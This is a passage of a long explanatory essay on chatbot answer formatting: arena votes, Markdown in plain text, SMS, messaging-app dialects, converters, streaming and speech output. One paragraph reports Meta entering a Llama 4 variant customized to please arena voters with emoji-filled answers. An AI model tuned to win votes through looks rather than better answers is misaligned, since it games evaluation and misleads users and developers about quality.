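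The votes alone aren't enough to tell which reading is right. Suppose a model gives correct answers under clear headings to questions it can handle well, and writes two vague paragraphs for the rest. Voters who care only about correctness will choose the answers with headings, and the analysis will give headings a positive weight. Adjusting for the model's strength doesn't fix this, because strength is the model's average and the difference here is between its own answers.

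Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, reports in its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) that users of its arena preferred answers that were longer, more formatted and slower to load. The company guesses that people took the delay as a sign of careful thought, but admits that something it didn't measure could explain all three results. The votes are therefore weak evidence for adding bold to a chatbot's answers, just as they are weak evidence for slowing it down.

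The question matters beyond the rankings because companies can train models to win votes. In 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 model, which reached second place. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users later noticed the public version lacked the experimental version's expressive, emoji-filled answers. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to please voters. If voters reward formatting for its looks, training models to win votes will produce more formatting without improving the answers.

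### What a randomized test would add

An experimenter could format one answer in two ways, keep the words the same, and randomly choose which version each voter compares with a rival answer. Both versions would have the same correctness, completeness and tone, so any difference in their share of votes would come from the formatting. LMSYS announced plans for randomized trials in 2024, and two years later Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for such an experiment. They predict that formatting will affect votes more after one exchange than after several, and suggest recording how long people look at each answer.

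Bold would be the easiest feature to test, since an experimenter can remove the asterisks without changing the wording. Bulleted explanations would be the hardest, because turning them into good prose means adding connecting words.

Even this experiment would show only that formatting wins votes, which we would expect under both readings. To tell them apart, the experimenter could also put a mistake into half of the answers, such as leaving out the instruction to rinse the kettle. Voters should find the mistake more often in the formatted version if bold and headers help them read, and less often if the formatting mainly impresses them. Asking voters to use the answer afterwards would be better still.

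### What the voters saw

All of these results come from voters who saw rendered formatting. Scale AI states that its chat interface displays Markdown as rich text. The evidence for Compar:IA is indirect. The study describes bold, headings and code blocks as visually apparent to voters, which suggests that they did not see raw asterisks and number signs. Compar:IA's first version was also built on Chatbot Arena's code, so the two probably displayed answers similarly.

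Votes from these sites therefore provide very little evidence about displays that show raw Markdown symbols. The preference could easily reverse there, since each bold phrase would add four asterisks and no emphasis. Scale AI showed users the output of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini as it came from the API, often without Markdown, in a window that could display formatting. Both models ranked low. Adjusting for Markdown alone moved o3 from 9th to 5th, while o4-mini gained points but stayed 12th. Developers whose applications render Markdown should probably make sure that the model uses it.

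Preferences can differ even between two services on one website. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the company noticed that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. Arena stopped adjusting the search ranking for style by default while it investigated.

The voters are also an unusual group of readers. At Scale AI, 89% had a college degree and the median age was 31. Compar:IA has no information about who its voters are. People who have trouble with dense text, and who might need formatting most, may be rare on both sites. Arena visitors also compare two answers side by side to judge them, whereas someone seeking practical help has one answer and wants to use it.

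### HTML instead of Markdown

A model can also write its answer as a web page. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of HTML*, a May 2026 post on the Claude blog, a member of the team behind the coding agent Claude Code describes having stopped using Markdown for almost everything. In Anthropic's *Using Claude Code* post, the writer explains that they tend not to read Markdown files of more than a hundred lines and can't get colleagues to read them either.

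HTML allows diagrams, colour, tabs and controls the reader can move. A page about a program can show the changed code with notes in the margin, and a page for planning work can let the reader drag tasks between columns. The reader can share either page as a link that opens in any browser. The kettle answer could include a button that starts a 30-minute timer, which Markdown can't provide.

The post also reverses Gruber's old argument, since people's dislike of raw HTML hardly matters when a model writes it and a browser displays it. Markdown is still easier to edit by hand, but the writer at Anthropic now usually asks Claude to make the changes. HTML generally uses more tokens, but the writer considers them worthwhile for a document that people will read.

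This is one enthusiast's experience, with no measurements, and the writer admits to being at the extreme end. The examples are long plans, code reviews and reports, which contain a lot for tabs and diagrams to organize, so they are weak evidence about a three-step answer in a chat window. As with a heavily formatted answer, a reader may trust a polished page more without having checked it more closely. HTML also depends on its display even more than Markdown does, because raw tags are harder to read past than asterisks.

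## Markdown where nothing renders it, or only part of it

The votes and most of the experiments on formatting come from displays that render markdown. Many answers end up elsewhere, such as in a text field on a web page, a programmer's log, a file, or a messaging app with its own formatting rules.

Suppose the kettle answer has grown. The user has also asked for quantities, a way to check the local water, the chemical reaction that produces limescale, and a reminder for the end of the half hour. A plain text field would show this:

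````text
# Descaling a kettle

1. **Fill** the kettle with equal parts water and white vinegar.
2. **Boil** it, then let it stand for 30 minutes.
3. **Empty** the kettle and wipe out the loosened scale.

**Rinse the kettle twice before you use it.**

| Kettle | Water | Vinegar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 litre | 500 ml | 500 ml |
| 1.7 litres | 850 ml | 850 ml |

Check your area on the [water hardness map](https://example.com/hardness).

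$$\mathrm{Ca(HCO_3)_2} \rightarrow \mathrm{CaCO_3} + \mathrm{H_2O} + \mathrm{CO_2}$$

```
sleep 1800 && echo "Empty the kettle"
```
````

The first seven lines are the original answer, followed by a table, a link, a formula in LaTeX (a typed notation for mathematics) and a block of code. Programmers call the rows of backticks around the code "fences". The command in the code block waits 1,800 seconds and then prints a reminder.

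The original answer is still easy to read. Someone who has never heard of Markdown would probably take the asterisks for emphasis, as Gruber intended. *Mastering Markdown*, which reproduces his guide to the syntax, explains that he picked punctuation marks that look like what they mean. Code is plain text anyway, so the reader only has to ignore the fences. The link is clumsier. A short web address doesn't interrupt the sentence much, but one full of tracking codes can be longer than the paragraph around it.

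The table is a borderline case. A patient reader can work it out because it has only two rows and short entries, but the columns don't line up, since Markdown doesn't require the writer to pad the cells with spaces. *Thoughts on Markdown* (2010), a blog post by a Markdown user, defends tables made of vertical bars as long as the writer spaces them nicely. It concedes that they look bad in a proportional font, where letters have different widths, and guesses that Gruber left tables out for this reason. Most text fields and messaging apps use proportional fonts.

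The formula is the hardest to read when it isn't rendered. It takes 84 characters in LaTeX, while `Ca(HCO3)2 → CaCO3 + H2O + CO2` takes 29 and is clearer to anyone who can't see the rendered version. Nested emphasis is also hard to read. In one of the dialects that Telegram accepts from chatbots, a phrase in underlined italics must be written as `___italic underline_**__`, with an empty pair of bold marks to separate the other marks.

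Gruber's claim that anyone can read Markdown therefore holds up fairly well for his 2004 version, which had no tables or formulas, but poorly for some of what assistants now write.

### When a program reads the answer

A person can ignore a stray symbol, but a program that expects a particular format usually can't.

A user might save the code block as a script and copy the backtick fences by mistake. The common Unix shells, the programs that run typed commands, run whatever is between backticks and replace it with the output. Here, the shell would wait half an hour, try to run the words "Empty the kettle" as a new command, and report that it can't find a program called Empty.

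Developers meet the same problem when they ask a model for data. A kettle app might need the settings as JSON data, like `{"minutes": 30, "rinses": 2}`. In a chat window, a model would sensibly put this in a code block, perhaps after a sentence like "Sure, here are the settings." But a JSON parser, the program that reads the data, stops with an error at the first backtick or the S of "Sure". Developers can write code that keeps only the text from the first curly bracket to the last, but this fails if the introductory sentence also contains a curly bracket.

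If the model returns a table as comma-separated values with a code fence above it, a spreadsheet may import the file with the row of backticks as the column heading and show no error to alert the developer.

Ordinary software can cause the same trouble. Slack turned off upgrade notices in one of its command-line tools because they appeared alongside JSON output and interfered with other programs reading it.

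Structured output keeps the model from wrapping its answer in a code fence or opening with a greeting. The developer sends a schema that describes the fields the answer must have and the type of value in each. As the model writes each part of the answer, the service allows only text that keeps the answer valid under the schema. If the answer has to begin with a curly bracket, the model can't begin with a backtick or "Sure". Coding agents often get a similar benefit from tools that take a file's contents as a separate field, so the model can explain the file to the user without putting the explanation in the file.

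The schema controls only the structure of the answer, so a field for the first step could still contain `**Fill** the kettle`, and the asterisks would appear if the app showed that field as plain text. The JSON can also be incomplete if the model reaches its length limit.

### Terminals, email and text messages

A terminal normally uses a fixed-width font, so a table with padded cells lines up unless its rows are wider than the window and wrap. It can show bold and colour through control codes, but it has no larger type for headings. A program that prints the model's answer unchanged leaves the Markdown raw. A program that converts the Markdown to control codes has to check where the output is going, because if the user redirects it to a file, the codes end up in the file. Many editors show them as `[1mFill[0m`, which is harder to read than `**Fill**`.

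Email can carry HTML, so it can show almost any formatting a model produces if the application converts the Markdown first. If the application puts the raw Markdown into an HTML email instead, the mail program treats each line break as a space, so the heading, the three steps and the warning run together in one paragraph with the asterisks still in place. In *That Markdown and web look* (2012), a blogger who dislikes HTML email admits to using it for messages with lists, because line breaks and indentation in plain-text email tend to change on the way to the recipient.

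Markup in text messages can cost money. A text message holds 140 bytes, according to *What is UCS-2 Character Encoding* by Twilio, a company that sends texts for other companies' applications. That is enough for 160 characters in GSM-7, the compact alphabet that phone networks use by default. If the text contains even one character from outside that alphabet, Twilio switches the whole message to an encoding that fits only 70. Longer texts are split into segments, which Twilio says hold 153 characters each in GSM-7 and 67 in the other encoding.

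All 240 characters of the original kettle answer are in GSM-7, so it needs two segments. Deleting the asterisks and the number sign would leave 222 characters, which still need two segments, so this markup looks untidy but doesn't add a segment. The backtick is not in GSM-7, so if the model put a single word in code formatting, the answer would need four segments. Curly quotation marks, long dashes and emoji have the same effect.

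The vertical bars in a table use up less of an SMS message's character limit. Messangi's *SMS encoding and character limits* lists them among the characters that count double, along with square brackets, curly brackets and tildes. The 16 bars in the kettle table would count as 32 characters.

Some services edit messages before sending them. *Smart character encoding*, a help page from the messaging company Customer.io, describes automatically replacing certain characters with GSM-7 equivalents. This lowers the customer's bill, because every segment counts towards it, but the recipient still sees the rest of the markup.

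### Messaging apps with their own dialects

Messaging apps are harder to format for than plain text fields because they render some Markdown and change the meaning of other parts. The table compares the syntax in Slack's *Formatting message text*, Slack's *Markdown block*, WhatsApp's *How to format your messages* and the guides from Telegram and Discord. Slack and Telegram appear twice because each has an older syntax and a newer one closer to standard Markdown.

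| Where the text goes | Bold | Headings | Lists | Links with a label | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack, older syntax | `*bold*` | No | As typed | Own syntax | No |
| Slack, markdown block | `**bold**` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Since March 2026 |
| Telegram, MarkdownV2 | `*bold*` | No | As typed | Yes | No |
| Telegram, rich messages | `**bold**` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Discord | `**bold**` | Three sizes | Yes | Yes | No |
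| WhatsApp | `*bold*` | No | Yes | No | No |

Much of the trouble comes from the number of asterisks. Standard Markdown uses one asterisk on each side for italic and two for bold, but Slack's older syntax uses one for bold. Text marked as italic in standard Markdown therefore appears bold there, and MagicBell's *Slack Text Formatting* warns developers that text marked as bold keeps its asterisks.

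Some strings in Slack's older syntax also trigger actions. The text `<!channel>` in an app's message notifies everyone in the channel. Slack warns that if an app passes on outside text with automatic parsing switched on, an `@everyone` in that text could notify an entire workspace. It tells developers to replace `&`, `<` and `>` with codes unless they want the special behaviour. A user could trigger these notifications through a chatbot by asking the model to write one of the strings.

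Slack's newer markdown block exists largely because of language models. Slack recommends it for apps that expect Markdown from a model, and translates the Markdown itself, up to 12,000 characters per message. In March 2026, Slack added support for tables, task lists, dividing lines and headers of different sizes (*New supported markdown types for rich text in Block Kit*).

Slack's markdown block also has limits. In Classmethod's *I tried the new blocks in Slack Block Kit [General Display Edition]*, a test by a Japanese company, all headings came out the same size, despite Slack's announcement, and images became links. A developer, jcgillet, reported in *markdown block type not supported when sending via WebhookClient / response_url* that a heading and table worked when an app posted them normally, but that Slack returned an error when the app sent the same block as a reply to a typed command.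 Phone notifications use a separate text field. If the developer fills that field with the model's original string, a message can look right in the channel but show raw Markdown on the lock screen.

Telegram's MarkdownV2 fails more abruptly. A question on a programmers' forum, *Why is . a reserved character in MarkdownV2 in Telegram's Bot API*, quotes the rule that a backslash must precede any of 18 characters, including the hyphen, exclamation mark and full stop, when they aren't part of the formatting. The original kettle answer breaks this rule eight times, with seven full stops and a number sign, so Telegram would refuse to send it. In *Encoding string to Telegram*, a developer using Telegram's older Markdown mode couldn't send an alert about a boiler room because the equipment's name contained three underscores. Telegram treated the third as the start of an italic phrase that never ended.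 Adding a fourth underscore got the message through but changed the name.

Fla's *Telegram now supports rich formatting for chatbots* reported on Telegram's rich messages in June 2026. These messages follow GitHub's version of Markdown where possible and would display everything in the longer kettle answer, including the LaTeX formula. The documentation for grammY, a toolkit for building Telegram bots, lists limits of 32,768 characters per message and 20 columns per table in *InputRichMessage*. `*Fill*` is italic in a rich message but bold in MarkdownV2, so a developer has to know both the app and the kind of message it is sending.

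Discord would display the original kettle answer correctly, with its heading, numbers and bold. The added table would appear as rows of words and vertical bars because Discord doesn't support tables, according to Markdown Guide. Two underscores on each side of a word underline it on Discord but make it bold in standard Markdown.

On WhatsApp, the numbered steps would become a formatted list, but the number sign would stay in front of the title and the link would keep its brackets. WhatsApp says users can't turn formatting off, so a file name such as `_draft_` loses its underscores and turns italic unless the writer marks it as code.

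Whether a list displays properly can depend on the device, even within one app. Microsoft's *Format your bot messages* says that text messages from bots in Teams, its workplace chat app, can show lists on a desktop computer but not on an iPhone or an Android phone. A developer who tests the kettle answer only on a laptop would see three correctly formatted steps and have no reason to suspect a problem on phones.

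### Converting one answer for many apps

An application that sends answers to several of these apps needs a converter. *Markdown formatting* describes one in detail for OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people use through their existing messaging apps.

It first separates the words from their formatting. For the first step of the kettle answer, the converter would store the text "1. Fill the kettle" and, separately, a note that the characters from position 3 up to position 7 are bold. The number stays in the text, but the asterisks don't. It stores links the same way, as a stretch of text plus an address. After that, writing the answer for each app is fairly mechanical:

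```text
From the model:  1. **Fill** the kettle
For Slack:       1. *Fill* the kettle
For Telegram:    1. <b>Fill</b> the kettle
For Signal:      1. Fill the kettle     (bold from 3 to 7)
```

Signal, a private messaging app, takes plain text and a separate list of the positions to format, so no markup characters can end up in the message. The positions have to be exact, and Signal counts most emoji as two units. If a flame emoji and a space came before a bold "Fill", a program that counted the emoji as one unit would bold the space and "Fil" instead. Slack and Telegram treat "<" as the start of a tag, so a converter has to replace that character with a code in an answer that mentions a hardness of "< 60".

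Long answers also have to fit each app's length limit, which is 4,096 characters for an ordinary Telegram message. OpenClaw splits the stored text before adding any markup. If it did this the other way round, the cut could fall between `<b>` and `</b>`, leaving one message with a tag that never closes and another with a closing tag that has nothing to close. Suppose the limit falls in the middle of the warning about rinsing. OpenClaw divides the bold stretch in two and marks each part separately:

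```text
First message ends:     <b>Rinse the kettle twice</b>
Second message begins:  <b>before you use it.</b>
```

OpenClaw can send an answer in parts while the model is still writing it. It splits the text between paragraphs if possible, otherwise at a line break, then at the end of a sentence, then at a space. It avoids splitting a code block, but if the block is too long for one message, it closes the fence at the end of the first message and opens a new one in the second.

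OpenClaw lists Discord, WhatsApp, iMessage, Teams and others as plain text and converts only tables for them, although several of these apps can show bold. Each additional markdown dialect needs its own code and tests, so developers have to decide which ones are worth supporting.

### What to do with a table

A converter needs a fallback for tables because, unlike bold text, they may be unreadable without their formatting. OpenClaw lets developers choose among four table settings for each app.

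The usual one puts the table in a code block and pads the cells with spaces. Code blocks use a fixed-width font, so the columns line up:

```text
| Kettle     | Water  | Vinegar |
| ---------- | ------ | ------- |
| 1 litre    | 500 ml | 500 ml  |
| 1.7 litres | 850 ml | 850 ml  |
```

Putting the table in a code block keeps the comparison intact, but the rows are already 33 characters wide with three short columns. Adding a column of comments would make them wrap or run off the side of a phone screen. Links and bold text in the cells also stop working, because a code block shows markup as plain text.

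For WhatsApp and Signal, OpenClaw turns each row into labelled bullet points instead, along these lines:

```text
1 litre
- Water: 500 ml
- Vinegar: 500 ml
1.7 litres
- Water: 850 ml
- Vinegar: 850 ml
```

A table rewritten as a list, with each value on its own line, fits any screen and doesn't need a fixed-width font. It suits a reader looking up one kettle, but it is worse than a table for comparing kettles because figures that were in one column are now several lines apart. A table of ten kettles with price, capacity and weight would become 40 lines, and the reader would have to remember prices while scrolling.

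Of the other two settings, one sends a native table where the app accepts it, and the other leaves the raw text unchanged. Native tables are clearly the best choice where they exist, but the converter has to be updated as apps add support for them. Telegram introduced native tables between the May 2026 and July versions of OpenClaw's *Markdown formatting*, and only the July version includes a setting for them. Vercel's *Chat SDK now supports rich text in Telegram* announces a similar change to a chatbot toolkit that previously flattened this formatting into text.

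### Markup that arrives before it is finished

A chat window that displays an answer as the model writes it has to render incomplete Markdown repeatedly. If `2. **Boil` has arrived without its closing asterisks, a simple renderer shows the opening pair, because the CommonMark specification treats two asterisks with no partner as ordinary text. When the closing pair arrives, the asterisks disappear and the word turns bold. Raw link syntax stays visible for longer, with the brackets and a growing web address on the screen until the final bracket arrives. Code blocks avoid this problem because CommonMark treats an unclosed fence as running to the end of the text, so the code looks right from its first line.

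The flicker is usually brief, but if the user presses stop or the answer reaches its length limit, the unfinished markup stays on the screen.

An application can avoid the flicker by holding text back until its formatting is clear, but this delays the answer slightly. It can instead add the missing asterisks temporarily, although it will sometimes guess wrong. Neither option helps much with a table until its second row arrives.

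Messaging apps add another difficulty because they generally deal in whole messages. OpenSkyNet's *Streaming and Chunking*, a copy of OpenClaw's documentation from spring 2026, describes two ways around this. OpenClaw can send each finished block as a separate message, or post a preview and keep editing it. Sending finished blocks means the reader never sees half a bold phrase but may wait a while for a long code block. A preview shows text sooner, but every edit has to be valid by itself, and in Telegram's MarkdownV2 an edit that ends halfway through a bold phrase produces an error.

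Telegram's newer rich messages have a method for showing a message before it is complete. The bot sends a series of drafts, which Telegram shows as a temporary preview for 30 seconds. The bot must then send the complete message, or the user will have nothing once the preview disappears.

### Should the model adapt, or the application?

A developer can have the model write in a format the display supports, usually through an instruction in the prompt, or let it write ordinary Markdown and convert the result.

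An instruction is easy to add, and it can change the answer itself. A model told that its answer will be sent as a text message can leave out the heading, shorten the steps and describe a comparison in a sentence. Instructions are much less dependable for getting a Markdown dialect right. A model trained on large amounts of standard Markdown will sometimes use two asterisks where Slack uses one. Telegram rejects a message with an escaping error, so if the model handled only seven of the eight characters in the kettle answer correctly, the user would receive no message.

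Fitting the formatting to the display also assumes that an answer will be read on only one. A Teams message may appear on a laptop and a phone, and people forward answers or paste them into documents. If the model left out formatting because the first display couldn't show it, the formatting will also be missing on later displays that could.

Some developers ran into this loss when OpenAI made plain text the default for GPT-5 in its API. In *Markdown Formatting Issues with GPT-5*, an August 2025 discussion on OpenAI's forum, people whose applications rendered Markdown complained that they couldn't get it back consistently, and one called this the main obstacle to using the model in their product. Another participant proposed letting the model write plain text and having a second, specially trained model add the formatting. An engineer who used GPT-5 to transcribe technical documents objected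 that the second model couldn't recover a subscript once it had become an ordinary character, because the text would no longer show that it had been one. The complaints come from people who had trouble with one model, so they don't show how common the problem was. The engineer's objection, however, applies to any model that writes plain text first.

A converter keeps the formatted original and applies the same rules every time. Developers can test it, and they don't have to change the prompt when they add another app. But they have to write and maintain code for each dialect, or use a toolkit or a platform feature that handles the conversion, such as Slack's markdown block.

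Converters also carry over any mistakes in the model's Markdown. If the model gives the size of a box as `20*15*10` cm without escaping the asterisks, a converter that follows CommonMark will treat them as markup for italics. In an app that gets plain text, the reader would then see "201510 cm", which is worse than the raw text.

A converter's limits are clearest when the structure of the response doesn't suit the display. If the model has explained limescale in four disconnected bullets, a converter can remove the hyphens but can't add the missing causal links between the points. If it turns a table into bullets, a sentence that mentions "the right-hand column" will refer to something that is no longer there. A report with six headings will still be structured as a report when it is sent as a series of text messages.

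It makes sense to leave the syntax to the application, since programs are good at details such as putting backslashes before full stops, and to have the model decide how much structure the answer needs. The developer therefore has to tell the model something about where the answer will be displayed, even if a converter handles all the markup. In the kettle example, both rows of the table just repeat the instruction to use equal parts of water and vinegar. A model told that it was writing a text message could leave the table out, while a converter would turn it into bullets and lengthen the original answer from two segments to three.

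## Formatted answers read aloud

Voice assistants, automated phone lines and read-aloud buttons in chat apps turn answers into speech. Speech has no large type, indentation or bold, so when a model formats an answer for a screen, the listener either loses the formatting or hears the symbols read out as words.

### Two ways to produce speech

Most voice systems have one of two designs. In the older one, called a cascade, one program transcribes what the user says, a language model writes an answer, and text-to-speech software reads it aloud. The newer one is a single speech-to-speech model, which takes in audio and produces audio directly. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026), a test for voice agents that handle business calls, also describes a hybrid, in which the model takes in the user's audio directly but separate software speaks its answer.

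In a cascade, the language model may be the same one that writes for chat windows, and it still tends to use Markdown. Models that take audio as input but write text do too. In *Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested one such model on 34 requests suited to conversation. Without instructions about speech, its answers averaged 326 words, and 13.5% of their content was impossible to pronounce.

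A speech-to-speech model produces speech without passing text to a speech engine, so it has no asterisks to read out. Its developers may still have to remove Markdown when they turn written conversations into spoken training data. *Audio Interaction Model* (2026) includes a prompt that has a language model remove Markdown, bullets, web addresses and emoji and spell out numbers before a speech engine converts the text to audio. The rules in *MOSS-Speech* (2025), which describes a speech-to-speech model that works without text guidance, also call for shorter sentences, spoken connectives such as "in other words", and giving the reasoning before the answer when a question is complex.

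A model that produces audio directly can still recite nine options in a row. Bogavelli and colleagues scored how easy agents' turns were to take in and found no clear difference between the designs.

### The kettle answer through a speech engine

Suppose a cascade passes the kettle answer to a speech engine unchanged. Engines treat symbols differently, but one that pronounced all of them would begin like this:

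> Hash descaling a kettle. One. Asterisk asterisk fill asterisk asterisk the kettle with equal parts water and white vinegar.

The answer has 42 words to speak, including the three step numbers, and reading the markup aloud would add 17 more. An engine that skips asterisks would avoid most of the extra words, but the bolded warning about rinsing would then sound like any other sentence. The heading has no full stop, so the engine might run it into the first step ("descaling a kettle one fill the kettle"). The step numbers would probably work best, since "one", "two" and "three" make sense aloud.

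The developer can remove the markdown symbols before the text is read aloud. Some speech engines also accept SSML, a tag language for speech, so a converter could turn the end of a heading into a pause and bold into stress. This would make the short kettle answer understandable, if a little stiff.

It wouldn't be enough for the longer version of the answer, with its table, link, formula and code. Without the vertical bars, the table would sound like this:

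> Kettle, water, vinegar. One litre, five hundred millilitres, five hundred millilitres. One point seven litres, eight hundred and fifty millilitres, eight hundred and fifty millilitres.

The listener has to remember the column names and count along each row to know which figure is for the vinegar. Deleting the web address leaves the listener with an instruction to check a map they can't open. If the clean-up also deletes the code, it deletes the reminder too.

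Cleaning up the text afterwards also adds a noticeable delay, needs complete sentences before it can start, and has to suit each speech engine's input format, as Thonet, Rozen and Besacier (2026) point out in *Ready to Speak*. A one-second pause matters more in a conversation than in a chat window, where the user can watch the text arrive.

The larger problem is that people can't scan speech or look back over it as they can with a page. Someone who only wants to know how long to leave the vinegar in has to listen until the voice reaches that step. A listener who hears "one" doesn't know whether there will be three steps or twelve. And when the half hour is up, the listener has to remember step 3 or ask to hear it again.

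### Rewriting it for the ear

A version for listening might be:

> To descale a kettle, fill it with half water and half white vinegar. Boil it, then leave it for half an hour. After that, empty it, wipe out the loose scale, and rinse it twice before you use it.

The heading is now the opening words of the first sentence, and "then" and "after that" replace the numbers. Rinsing is now the last step instead of a separate warning. The answer is 39 words long and takes about 15 seconds to read aloud at 158 words a minute, the speed that Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) measured for one synthetic voice in *Same Words, Different Judgments*. For comparison, *UltraVoice* (2025) generated spoken answers with a prompt that specified 15 to 30 seconds of speech and ruled out parentheses and numbered lists.

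The wait in the middle also gives the assistant a natural place to stop:

> Fill the kettle with half water and half white vinegar, boil it, and leave it for half an hour. Don't drink from it yet, because it'll need rinsing. Tell me when the time's up and I'll take you through the rest.

The listener now has less to remember. But splitting an answer is risky if the second half contains a warning, since the user may never ask for that half, so the rinsing is mentioned in the first half here. For a longer procedure, the assistant could start by saying how many steps there are. On a page, preview sentences worked nearly as well as headings for readers who were looking for structure, and in speech they are one of the few remaining ways to signal it.

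Explanations need a different kind of rewriting. The bulleted account of limescale would sound like four unrelated remarks. Even the prose version uses "bicarbonate", "carbonate" and "calcium carbonate" within a few seconds of each other, and these are harder to tell apart by ear than in print. A speaker would more likely say that heating hard water turns some of its dissolved minerals into a chalky solid, which sticks to the element. This leaves out some of the chemistry, which the listener can ask for.

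### What listeners objected to

Cho, Jedema and colleagues (2024), in *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models*, did some of the earliest work on whether chatbot answers suit speech. They had GPT-4 answer 80 requests that someone might make aloud, such as how to start running. Three people judged each answer as text and as audio from Amazon's speech software, scoring six qualities from 0 to 2. An answer could lose points for being too short or too long.

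| Quality | Read | Heard |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| Helpfulness | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| Correctness | 1.97 | 1.99 |
| Amount of information | 1.72 | 1.59 |
| Length | 1.70 | 1.44 |
| Ease of understanding | 1.84 | 1.77 |

The first three scores barely changed, so people thought the answers were just as good in substance when they heard them. The other three fell by more than chance would explain, and the score for length fell most. When people marked an answer down for its length, they found it too long about 90% of the time.

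The survey compared the same answers in two media, so it is good evidence that people want shorter answers when they listen. It is weaker evidence about formatting, because the six scores don't separate annoyance at a list from annoyance at its length.

### Prompting and training for speech

Cho and colleagues then tried to improve the answers in two ways. The first was a prompt based partly on advice from radio journalism, where listeners can't go back. The radio guides recommend simple words, one idea per sentence with the subject near the start, and few names and numbers. They also warn against hyphenated adjectives and tongue twisters. The prompt included some of this advice, along with instructions based on the survey. The model was to keep answers compact and avoid parentheses, lists and anything else that can't be spoken. If a task had many steps, it was to give only the first three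 to five and ask whether the user was ready for more. A longer version of the prompt included sample answers.

The second method was to train the model. Cho and colleagues generated about 20,000 pairs of answers, using several models and prompts so that some answers suited speech much better than others. People listened to both answers in full, without seeing the text, and chose one. The researchers used these choices to train two small open models, Falcon 7B and OLMo 7B. Their main training method, direct preference optimization, makes a model more likely to produce the kind of answer people chose and less likely to produce the kind they rejected.

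Both methods helped, and combining them worked best. In tests with 60 pairs of answers each, listeners preferred the combined version to the original model, or called it a tie, about three-quarters of the time. Prompting alone cut GPT-4's average answer from 182 words to 37, or from about 69 seconds to 14 at the speed of the synthetic voice above, and reduced the average number of unpronounceable characters from 35 to less than one. GPT-4 with the prompts won or tied 88.3% of comparisons against GPT-4 without them.

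GPT-4's answers lost most of their words and nearly all of their symbols at once, so its result can't show which change listeners cared about. Falcon's result is more informative because its answers were already short, at 45 words, and had almost no symbols. After prompting and training, they had 51 words and slightly more symbols, and listeners still preferred them to the originals. Listeners' reasons included a more conversational tone and better follow-up questions. About 12% of the cases where the trained Falcon beat the prompted one involved avoiding a list. Asked for three animals that lay eggs, the prompted model answered "1. Chicken 2. Frog 3. Turtle", while the trained one put its three animals in a sentence.

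An answer can also be too short. Asked which country had once ruled Goa, the trained Falcon replied only "Portugal", and listeners preferred GPT-4's longer answer, which added something about Goa. Zhao and colleagues found a similar problem with their Japanese model. A prompt asking for spoken style cut its answers from 326 words to 66 and the unpronounceable content from 13.5% to 3.7%. But the average score from an automatic judge, which rated how well the answers suited speech on a five-point scale, rose only from 2.91 to 2.94. Training without the prompt left the answers long and raised the score only to 2.97. Training and the prompt together raised it to 3.44, with answers averaging 78 words. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the prompt alone may have cut the answers too much. The test had only 34 questions and no human listeners scored the answers, so the exact gap matters less than the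 pattern, which matches what Cho and colleagues found in English.

Prompts don't always work, which is one argument for training. Even with the prompt and examples, GPT-4 produced a list or something unpronounceable in 13.6% of its answers, compared with 1.2% for the trained Falcon. That version of GPT-4 is several generations old, so the figure is a poor guide to current models.

Thonet and colleagues show that a model can be trained to write for speech with far fewer than 20,000 examples. They trained a small model on as few as ten pairs of answers, in which one answer suited a speech engine and the other contained symbols, abbreviations or web addresses. The examples came from a fictional coffee shop's assistant and from recipes. Their preferred method gave the best overall balance between speakability and helpfulness. For recipes, though, a plain prompt produced more speakable text than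 that method did with ten examples, so a developer with few examples might start with a prompt.

One of their measures was a round trip, in which a speech engine reads the answer aloud, a speech recognizer transcribes the recording, and a program counts the differences from the original text. This catches text that the engine garbles, but it can also penalize speech that a person would understand. If the engine correctly reads "500 ml" as "five hundred millilitres", the words in the transcript won't match the original. The test also can't detect that an answer is too long for a listener.

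To get an answer right, a model may also need to write things nobody would want to hear, such as the steps of a calculation. *Think, Verbalize, then Speak* (2025) lets the model reason in whatever form suits it, then adds a stage that turns the result into speakable sentences before it is read aloud.

### The same answers, read and heard

If people want different things when they listen, the votes companies collect from readers may be a poor guide to spoken answers. Broukhim and colleagues tested this with 100 requests from real chatbot conversations, each with two answers by language models. They randomly assigned people either to read the answers or to hear a synthetic voice read them. Each person rated about 20 pairs on a hidden scale from 1 to 100 and then chose a winner or a tie. Listeners had to play each recording to the end before they could replay it. After the researchers excluded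 people who failed an attention check, 94 raters remained (48 readers and 46 listeners). Each answer got 8 to 10 ratings in each medium.

Individual raters were unreliable in both the audio and text groups. Broukhim and colleagues measured consistency with the intraclass correlation, which is near 0 when ratings are mostly noise and 1 when they agree perfectly. It was 0.31 for a single audio rater and 0.24 for a single text rater. Averaging about nine raters raised it to 0.81 and 0.74, so a company would need several listeners per answer to trust the result. The differences between audio and text were too small to rule out chance.

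The readers' favourite and the listeners' favourite were the same for only 53 of the 100 requests, about what chance would produce. Much of this disagreement may be noise. On a subset of 30 requests, the researchers split the raters within each group into random halves. Two halves of the readers agreed on the winner only 54% of the time, and two halves of the listeners 56%. Half a group gives noisier averages than a whole one, so the comparison isn't exact, but it shows that the 53% alone is weak evidence that reading and listening lead to different choices.

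The individual ratings provide better evidence. A statistical model fitted them clearly better when it let the effect of listening vary from request to request. Listening strengthened some preferences and weakened or reversed others, with no overall shift towards one kind of answer.

Both readers and listeners rated longer answers higher, but the effect was smaller for listeners. An answer one standard deviation longer gained 4.9 points from readers and 3.5 from listeners, a difference that was barely statistically significant. When listeners chose a winner, their ratings of the two answers were 28 points apart on average, compared with 42 for readers. A more expressive voice closed about 61% of that gap, so the voice was partly responsible. Both groups slightly favoured whichever answer came second.

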